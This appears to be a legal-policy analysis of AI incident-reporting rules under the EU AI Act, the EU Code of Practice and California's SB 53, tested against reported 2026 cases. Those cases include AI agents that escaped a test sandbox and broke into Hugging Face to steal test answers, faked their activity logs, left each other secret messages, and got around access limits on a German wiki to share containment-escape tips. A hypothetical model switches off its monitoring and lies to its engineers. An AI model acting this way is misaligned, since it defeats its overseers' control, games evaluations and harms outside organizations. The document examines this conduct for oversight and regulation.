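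The European Commission also acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice have another reason to follow them, because the Code asks signatories to read its safety chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance. This request conflicts with the glossary, which gives priority to the Act's definition.

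A company that hasn't signed the EU Code of Practice would have to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and might face more requests for information. So any company that loses its model weights would be wise to report it. But if the Commission fined a company for not reporting, the company would have a respectable argument in court.

Measure 9.3 and the Commission's wording also differ over which breaches count. Measure 9.3 applies when the involvement of a company's model "led to" the breach. That fits a model that breaks into another company's servers, but it fits an ordinary theft of weights badly, because the model was stolen and did not cause the break-in. The Commission's wording clearly covers the theft, which is a breach related to the model, but only arguably covers a model's break-in at an unrelated company.

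Summaries for companies tend to skip these difficulties. For example, the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the breach alongside the harms named in the Act without mentioning that Article 3(49) omits it. The uncertainty now affects real incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI submitted. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportable but doubts that future incidents will be.

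### Reporting on suspicion

A developer will often hear of a harm long before it can prove that its model was the cause. Samwald and colleagues therefore ask signatories to report when they either establish a causal link or "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that there is one.

Suppose malware permanently destroys a hospital's patient records, and the developer of a systemic-risk model finds in its logs that a user asked for very similar code a week earlier. The developer can't confirm that this user carried out the attack or that the attacker used that code. Under the suspicion standard, it should probably report anyway and keep investigating.

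No one has defined how likely "reasonable likelihood" is. The draft guidance uses similar language about causation for high-risk systems, in a garbled sentence that seems to treat "reasonably likely" as more probable than not. If the same meaning applied to models, a developer that saw a one-in-three chance that its model had caused a death would not have to report it. A lower threshold would better serve the purpose of early warning, and the EU Code of Practice makes a mistaken report fairly low-risk. Signatories can note which facts they don't have yet, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this last principle will hold in practice.

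The suspicion standard covers only doubt about the cause. Measure 9.3 refers to a suspected causal relationship between the model and a disruption, breach, death or other harm, which assumes that the harm has happened. This matters most for security breaches. If a company knows that an intruder entered its network but not whether they reached the model's weights, it is unsure whether a theft took place, and the standard doesn't clearly apply. If the logs show that the intruder opened the weight files but not whether they copied them out of the company's systems, the broad meaning of exfiltration resolves the doubt, because it can include access alone.

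In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the Commission asks providers to file an initial report before the deadline if they can't yet tell whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible. The EU Code of Practice has no matching instruction, but a developer that did the same would be hard to criticize.

In Measure 9.1, Samwald and colleagues try to stop companies from avoiding suspicion of a serious incident by not looking for one. Signatories promise to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models were involved in a serious incident. They also promise to tell users, customers and companies that build on their models how to report one. These outside sources are especially important when a company has published a model's weights, because other people then run the model on their own computers and the developer has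 no logs to search.

### Near misses

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose an AI agent at a water company tries to open the wrong valves and an engineer disconnects it with seconds to spare. Nobody drinks contaminated water, so the agent's developer has no serious incident to report. The OECD calls a potentially harmful event like this an "AI hazard" and reserves "incident" for actual harm, but Wei and Heim would count it as an incident.

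A near miss requires no incident report, but signatories of the EU Code of Practice take near misses into account when they identify a model's systemic risks, including near misses that involved similar models. They therefore need to keep records before a serious incident occurs. Samwald and colleagues point out that the relevant information is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the incident.

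A near miss can also force a company to review its safety framework. Signatories normally do this every twelve months, but must do it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. One example of such grounds is a near miss, even at another company, that probably means a model's risks are unacceptable. If a competitor's agent almost contaminated a city's water, a company with a similar agent may have to review its own framework. Near misses can also be grounds for updating a model report, in which a company explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

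The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss without ever receiving an incident report. A company that revises its framework must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it, along with a list of changes and the reasons for them, which should include the near miss if it prompted the revision. If a serious incident happens later, the company's full report on it should include any connected pattern from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. These could include earlier failed attempts to get a model to help with an attack.

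The weak point is that the company itself decides how much a near miss matters. If it concludes that the valve episode was a fluke and that its framework is sound, it can keep the record to itself. Separately from the duty to report serious incidents, the European Commission expects "proactive reporting" from providers of systemic-risk models, and a near miss would be a natural subject. But the document that sets out this expectation does not bind providers.

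Which of these procedures applies to stolen model weights depends on how the definition of a serious incident is read. If a breach must cause one of the four harms, a theft with no known misuse is only a near miss, and the AI Office might first learn of it from a revised safety framework months later. On the Commission's reading, the theft is a serious incident, and the company has to report it within days.

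## What counts as a critical safety incident in California

Under SB 53, a theft of model weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. This rule is clearer than EU law, under which it is hard to settle whether such a theft must be reported, but it gives California no early warning. Most of the state's definition works the same way, so a frontier developer usually has no incident to report until someone has been harmed.

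### The four categories

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted wording in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Category | What must happen | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury |
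| Catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk, which the law defines separately, materializes | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under two further conditions | None |

Stolen weights or loss of control count as a critical safety incident if even one person is injured, and the injury need not be serious. In this respect California's threshold is lower than the EU's, which requires death or serious harm to health. But property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of business records without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

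The law does not define loss of control. An agent that deletes files after misreading an instruction has made a mistake, and one that keeps working after its operators try to shut it down is clearly out of control. Many failures fall between these two cases.

SB 53 also lacks the suspicion standard in the EU Code of Practice. The duty to report begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and a month later someone uses an unidentified AI model to sabotage a factory, injuring two workers. The developer might suspect a connection, but it arguably hasn't discovered an incident until it can show that the stolen model was involved.

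### When a risk is catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a very large scale. Either more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses must exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

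- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Even among risks that meet this test, the law excludes those from lawful federal government activity and those from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). It also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value does not count toward the $1 billion, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*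 (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025.

The wording on human oversight leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, a familiar kind of crime. If a criminal directs a model through each stage of an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the attack probably isn't a critical safety incident, because a human was supervising the model. It would be a critical safety incident if an agent carried out the same attack on its own. A model's help with a biological weapon counts however closely a human directs the model.

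The single-incident rule could also matter when losses are spread across many victims. If an agent stole $20 million from each of 100 banks, for a total of $2 billion, the duty to report might depend on whether the thefts counted as one incident or 100.

The category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and doesn't repeat the numbers. The better reading is that the harm must still pass one of the two thresholds, though one could argue that smaller disasters of the same kind also count. If a nerve gas attack carried out with a model's help kills ten people, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries has not materialized. Arnold and Llerena (2026) also read the category as subject to the thresholds in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary on the state reporting laws.

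### What the deception category requires

Deception is the only category that can apply before anyone is hurt, so only reports of deception could give the state advance warning. It is also the hardest category to apply, because a developer has to report deception only if several conditions hold at once.

Suppose a developer uses a frontier model to maintain its training software. The model turns off a program that records its actions, then tells the engineers that the program is running normally.

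The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The recording program is plainly a form of monitoring, and the message to the engineers was false. To show deception, the developer would want the model's written reasoning and a full log of its actions, but the model switched off the log, which would have been the best evidence. Without these records, the developer couldn't rule out that the model turned the program off to free up memory and then repeated an outdated status message.

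Arnold and Llerena note that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended. A model that tries every available way to finish a task may get around a safeguard without hiding anything. It also matters who is deceived, because a model that lies to a customer or tricks another company's security system has not necessarily deceived its developer.

The deception must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them by giving it the chance, and the state would learn little from a report on every such test. The best evidence that an evaluation was designed for this purpose is the test plan, especially if the developer wrote it before the test began. The model in the example was doing ordinary work, so the exemption does not apply.

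It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a model deceives its developer during a test of something else. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, it would not cover deception during a test of hacking ability, because such a test is arguably not designed to elicit deception of the developer. A developer could answer that hacking consists largely of trickery, so anyone testing for it should expect some deception.

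Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not specify the baseline for this increase, which could be an earlier model or what the developer previously believed about this one. Either way, the developer would need test results showing what the model can do, and a plausible account of how the same behavior could lead to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. In the example, the model has evaded its developer's control, which is one of the listed causes of catastrophic risk. But if the model can do little more than tidy up code, the episode may not demonstrate a material increase in that risk.

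Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, while an incident that does little damage is far from a catastrophe. The developer makes the first judgment about whether the conditions are met, and if it would rather not report, it could often find at least one of them in doubt.

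### How the legislature raised the threshold

California's legislature considered a much broader definition before choosing this one. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, which would have required safety measures as well as disclosure. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them voluntarily. In July, Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill based on the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

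The same Assembly committee's analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes both the July 8 version of the bill and the amendments Wiener had agreed to make.

| Event | Bill of July 8, 2025 | Amendments of July 16, 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Reportable without any harm | No change | Only with death or bodily injury |
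| Loss of control | With death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Wording on property revised | Only with death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |
| Deception of the developer | No link to catastrophic risk needed | No change | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
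| Reaching a dangerous capability | Not reportable | Reportable the first time a model crosses a threshold that its developer has set | Not reportable |

The July amendments broadened the definition. Under the new category for capabilities, a developer would have had to tell the state when a model first reached a threshold set in the developer's own safety protocol, such as the ability to give expert help with a biological weapon.

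The amendments of September 5 then made the definition much narrower. According to the committee's September analysis, they were meant "to address opposition concerns" and limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The amendments also removed the category for dangerous capabilities. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

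Smaller changes to the definition of catastrophic risk had a similar effect. The July bill treated the ability to "assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability, whereas the enacted law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The July bill also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to add up the losses of the 100 banks.

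The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on September 12, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature's findings, in the act's opening section, fit the July definition better than the enacted one. They describe incident reports as a way to tell authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks" and to help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. But under the enacted definition, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability has no incident to report until the model causes harm or deceives the developer.

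### How high the threshold should be

One argument for a high threshold is that Cal OES has limited staff and must review every critical safety incident report developers submit. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, estimates that the agency's work under the law could cost in the low millions of dollars a year. When the bill still assigned the reports to the Attorney General, the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. An office of that size could review a few serious reports thoroughly, but probably not a report on every odd thing a model does.

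A harm requirement is also easier to apply, because a developer can usually determine whether someone has died, whereas engineers may reasonably disagree about whether a model has become more dangerous. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that the July bill could expose companies to investigation over what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". Other business groups complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. With a vague definition, the threat of such a fine would push cautious companies to report almost everything.

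In a letter about the July version of SB 53, the bill's sponsors also praised its "tightly defined set" of incidents and promised that it would impose little burden. That version made a theft of weights reportable even if no one was hurt, so the sponsors must have thought a definition could be tight without requiring harm.

Arnold and Llerena make the most developed case for a lower threshold. If companies report only events with deaths or massive damage, they argue, the government will learn little from the reports that it doesn't already know. The deception category has a different problem, which is that a developer often can't tell without a thorough investigation whether a model's behavior was really deceptive, or whether it points to a greater danger to the public. Reporting is supposed to produce that information, but SB 53 in effect requires the developer to have it before reporting.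 The reporting form has the same problem, because the developer must explain there why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no one is harmed. They would also have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. To limit the burden on companies, they suggest keeping the first report brief and asking for more only after the company has dealt with the problem, or if officials request it. They point out that SB 53 requires very little information in a report, which weakens the argument that more reports would be a heavy burden.

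The case for a lower threshold is strongest for stolen weights. The developer can't take a stolen copy back, so it should warn the state before anyone is injured. A confirmed theft is a definite event, and reporting it would take the developer a few hours at most. Such thefts should also be rare, so the reports are unlikely to overwhelm Cal OES.

The law needs some filter for reports of deception. Arnold and Llerena cite the testing organization METR, which found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. Not all cheating deceives a developer in order to subvert its controls, but under the July wording a company with thousands of agents might have had something to report every day. The enacted filter excludes too much, since it depends on a judgment about catastrophe that few developers could make within days of an incident.

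Arnold and Llerena's test would also be hard to apply, because a company can always claim that it expected what happened. They would therefore give a state agency the power to refine the rules over time. SB 53 does not let Cal OES refine the definition. The agency's only rulemaking power on incident reports is to designate federal rules that companies may follow instead.

### Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

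Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, even if nothing has gone wrong. Internal use includes a company's engineers using an unreleased model to write software. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives Cal OES another reasonable schedule in writing. Developers submit them through the same online portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

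The summaries fill a gap in the law's other disclosures. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, but the Assembly committee noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before then. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often using versions with fewer safeguards than the public ones.

The July bill would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites. The September amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries. Business groups still objected that a report every three months was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the collected summaries. The concern about theft is reasonable, because one agency would hold sensitive information about several companies' unreleased models. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict access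 to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

How much the state learns depends largely on the companies. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" but doesn't specify what the summary must contain, and a company that assesses its models less often has less to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind can reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them carelessly. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess risk from internal use. A company whose framework calls for quarterly assessments can't simply stop doing them, although the company writes the framework itself.

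If a model misled a developer's engineers and no one was hurt, the developer might decide that the event was not a critical safety incident and describe it in the next summary without reporting it. SB 53 does not explicitly require the summary to include such an event, but leaving out a serious one might breach the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

It is less certain that anyone outside Cal OES would learn of it. SB 53 expressly allows the agency to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits in state laws confusing, because assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

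### Proposals to amend SB 53

Pressure to change the definition grew after the state concluded that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener argued Newsom should have accepted his original, stronger proposal.

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the request would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so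 that models could not bypass a company's internal controls.

The word "could" makes this proposal important, because it would cover dangerous conduct before anyone was hurt. But it would not cover a theft of OpenAI's own weights, or a model that deceived its developer without threatening another organization. It also focuses on the development stage, which is only part of the problem. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident already applies to unreleased models, although a model early in its training may not yet have passed the computing threshold. A break-in during testing can go unreported mainly because of the harm requirement, and an amendment that only made companies monitor their models would leave that requirement in place.

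OpenAI's position had changed considerably. In a letter to Newsom a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had urged California not to duplicate the requirements of other democratic governments, and pointed to its plan to sign the EU Code of Practice. According to The Next Web, it did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, found the company's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the specific request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. OpenAI may also have made the request to advertise how capable its unreleased models are, but its motives don't affect whether the amendment is a good idea.

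The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and the legislature does not appear to have amended the definition since. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, still listed getting the government sufficient information about serious incidents as one of the things California needs to do (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

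SB 53's annual review may do little to improve its definition of a critical safety incident. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These determine which companies the law covers. The department has no such duty for the incident definition, so a change to it would probably have to start with the legislature. New York and Illinois use the same definition, and an amendment in California would not change theirs.

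## Which events each definition covers: the 2026 incidents and other test cases

Several times in 2026, AI models broke out of their developers' tests and got into other organizations' systems, with no known injuries. SB 53 probably didn't require a report of any of these incidents. EU law probably did require OpenAI to report the best-known one, the break-in at Hugging Face. But that depends on two disputed points: whether a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident, and whether the AI Act applies to a model its developer is still testing.

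### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from agents built on its models. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena identify the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

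The known damage was modest. No one was physically injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data.

The agents' conduct looked worse after METR published an investigation in late August. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are relevant to California's definition.

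### The Hugging Face incident under SB 53

Only SB 53's deception category could cover the incident, because the other three, including loss of control, require harm that did not occur. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, which also counted financial and property damage from a loss of control, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident.

The definition requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but unproven. The agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, but perhaps they were only using every available means to finish the task. Nobody outside the company knew whether they had hidden what they were doing. The faked logs remove much of that doubt, because a developer uses activity logs to monitor its agents, and an agent that falsifies them misleads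 the developer. OpenAI could still argue that the agents faked the logs to hide a minor shortcut rather than the escape.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exemption fits the wording better. The exemption is limited to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and the legislature would have had no reason to include that limit if the exemption covered whatever a model does during any safety test.

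Finally, the agents' conduct must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that an incident with so little damage meets this condition, but that may be too strict. The law names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both when they attacked a real company. OpenAI presumably tested its models because it expected them to be good at hacking. It did not expect them to attack an outsider without being told to, and that seems like new information about the risk.

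At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its findings, so his statement is weak evidence of how the agency would treat agents known to have faked their logs. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't show whether this incident met the law's conditions.

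The METR findings support a reasonable argument that OpenAI should have reported the incident. But a developer that decided not to report could easily defend itself by arguing that the catastrophic risk condition was not met, and Cal OES would have little reason to challenge that after publicly taking the same view.

### The Hugging Face incident under the EU definition

None of the four harms in Article 3(49) fits the incident well. Nobody died or fell ill. Even if a court treated a platform for sharing AI models as critical infrastructure, there is no sign of irreversible disruption, because Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. There is also no report of property that can no longer serve its purpose.

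The harm to fundamental rights comes closest. The EU's Charter protects personal data, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the incident affected customers in the EU. If the agents had copied the private data of many thousands of people, one could argue that this was a serious infringement. But the Commission's examples, listed in A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, are of a different kind. They include credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions and face recognition that often misidentifies people of certain backgrounds.

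The rules on cybersecurity breaches fit better. OpenAI signed the EU Code of Practice, and its models clearly led to a breach of the kind Measure 9.3 covers. The Commission's view is that Article 55 covers breaches related to a model or its infrastructure, which applies less clearly to a break-in at another company. But according to KQED, the agents first moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's own research network. That was arguably a breach of OpenAI's infrastructure too, and on the Commission's view it would have been reportable even if Hugging Face had kept the agents out.

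A company could still argue that a breach without one of the four harms is not a serious incident. That would be odd, because the event is so close to the risks the systemic-risk rules are meant to address. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offense among the risks that providers must address.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argued in October 2026 that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it, so no one had to settle the question in court. Their warning about future incidents is easy to support, because this case had several features that the next one might lack:

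- **OpenAI had signed the EU Code of Practice.** A company that hasn't, such as Meta, could argue that it never agreed to report breaches.
- **There was an outside victim with customers in the EU.** If the agents had escaped into OpenAI's own network and stopped there, the only breach would have been internal, and few people would ever have heard of it.
- **One of the models may already have been on sale.** If every model in a test is unreleased, its developer can argue that the Act doesn't apply at all.

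### Whether the AI Act applies to tests before release

The argument that OpenAI owed no report has three premises:

1. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.
2. The incident was part of such a test.
3. The models in the test were not yet on the market.

The Act's text gives good support for a broad exemption. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, model providers' duties begin once a model is on the market. Read literally, this means an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model in the Act's sense, so Article 55 does not apply to it.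 Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that this term refers to temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An unplanned escape fits that description poorly, even though Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world.

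The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but this would not help OpenAI much. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly because Recital 25 treats research aimed at products separately, and a company testing the next model it might sell is doing product research.

#### Duties that begin during development

Those who think the Act does apply often point to duties that start long before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the EU Code of Practice asks signatories to do so throughout the model's lifecycle, including development. According to Lexis+, the Commission also recognizes in its questions and answers on general-purpose models that some duties relate to the development stage. Recital 115, on incident reporting, refers to a serious incident caused by the "development or use" of a model.

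The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* reports a similar argument about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The argument is that the AI Office could seek some oversight of Mythos, even before release, if Anthropic planned to offer it in the EU.

Pistillo warns against confusing which models the Act covers with what a company must do before releasing a covered model. A duty to assess risks during development doesn't prove that the Act already applies to a model the company may never sell.

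The distinction does little harm for risk assessment, because a company can assess a model while building it and show the AI Office the results at release. But incident reports lose most of their value if they arrive late. If the duty took effect only at release, the AI Office might hear of an escape six months afterward, and if the company abandoned the model, it would never have to report the escape at all. This is a good reason to want the duty to start earlier, but it is a stronger reason for lawmakers to change the law than for judges to interpret it that way.

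#### Whether an escape is still part of the test

The Commission mainly argues that a test ends when the model escapes. An anonymous official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But according to Bot Mutiny, the official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly argued in MLex (2026) that the testing exemption must not create "a regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment.

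This argument is sensible as policy, and it responds well to the claim that the whole incident was a test, because OpenAI designed a hacking exercise in a closed environment that didn't include breaking into another company. But the argument doesn't show that the model was on the market. A virus that escapes from a lab can harm the public without anyone having sold it. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped, and the wording of the Act seems to support him.

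#### Internal use and related models on sale

A model might count as on the market before the public can use it. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. If engineers in OpenAI's European offices had been using the unreleased model every day to write software, then on Pistillo's reading the model would probably have been on the market already, and a hacking test run after that point would not be exempt.

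This argument has limits. Recital 97 also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo also accepts that the Act does not cover testing before any internal use, so a model that had only run in evaluations would still be exempt.

The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Case-by-case assessment gives little guidance to a company that has a few days to decide whether to file a report.

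The answer would be different if one of the models in the test had already been released. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased, whereas MLex describes the models that escaped as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time of the test, the exemption could not cover it, and OpenAI would have had to report any serious incident to which Sol contributed, whatever the other model's status. OpenAI could hardly have described the event without mentioning the unreleased model, so the AI Office would have learned about both.

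The answer is less clear if every model in the test is unreleased but one is closely related to a product. If that model is a further-trained version of the one on sale, the AI Office could reasonably treat the two as a single model at different stages of development. If it is a new model that shares little with the old one except its name, selling the old one shouldn't matter, though the incident would still be relevant to the product as a near miss with a similar model.

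The exemption would probably hold up in court for a test in which none of the models was on the market yet, because the text ties the duties on models to market placement, and a model that escapes has not been placed on the market. Lagodinsky has said that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered such a test. The case for a duty to report the Hugging Face incident is much stronger if Sol was on sale at the time.

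### Anthropic's three break-ins

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Most of the same questions apply here. No one reported an injury, so SB 53 would apply only if the models had deceived Anthropic itself. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

A similar case at Google shows why such events may not involve deception. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing login details that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. Mistaking a real company for part of a test is a dangerous error, but it is not an attempt to deceive the developer.

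In the EU, Anthropic is in roughly the same position as OpenAI. It signed the EU Code of Practice, its models led to security breaches at other organizations, and the testing exemption would protect it only if the models were not yet on the market. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Volunteering documents differs from filing a report under Article 55 because the company doesn't accept that it had a duty to send them.

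### The German wiki

In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI had allowed them to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The agents got around the restriction and left about 18,000 messages, swapping answers to test questions and tips for escaping containment. The public did not learn of the takeover until September 4.

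Three days later the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI. The news agencies AFP, in Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), and EFE, in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), reported this. Hennis calls the document a serious incident report, but AFP quotes Regnier as saying "an incident report". The difference may matter because the Commission also encourages companies to report events that do not meet the legal definition, and it did not name the provision under which OpenAI filed.

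Hennis tested the event against Article 3(49) and found it hard to classify. No one died, critical infrastructure kept running, and messages on a little-used wiki hardly amount to serious harm to property. The agents did deceive the site's security systems, so the event could be called a cybersecurity breach, but it would be hard to call it a serious one. OpenAI probably reported more than it had to. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading would have looked bad after OpenAI had publicly said it needed to disclose more.

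The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A company can apparently report a flooded wiki but not RubyGems, and outsiders can't easily tell whether either decision was wrong.

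The wiki also shows how poorly the EU's guidance fits groups of agents. The Act doesn't mention agents, although the European Commission considers its definitions broad enough to cover them. But the draft guidance on serious incidents is written for one system that fails once and causes one harm. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* objected to this during the consultation. A single post on DSEwiki would have been trivial, but it was worrying that thousands of agents were helping one another get around OpenAI's controls, which an investigator could not tell from any one message or agent.

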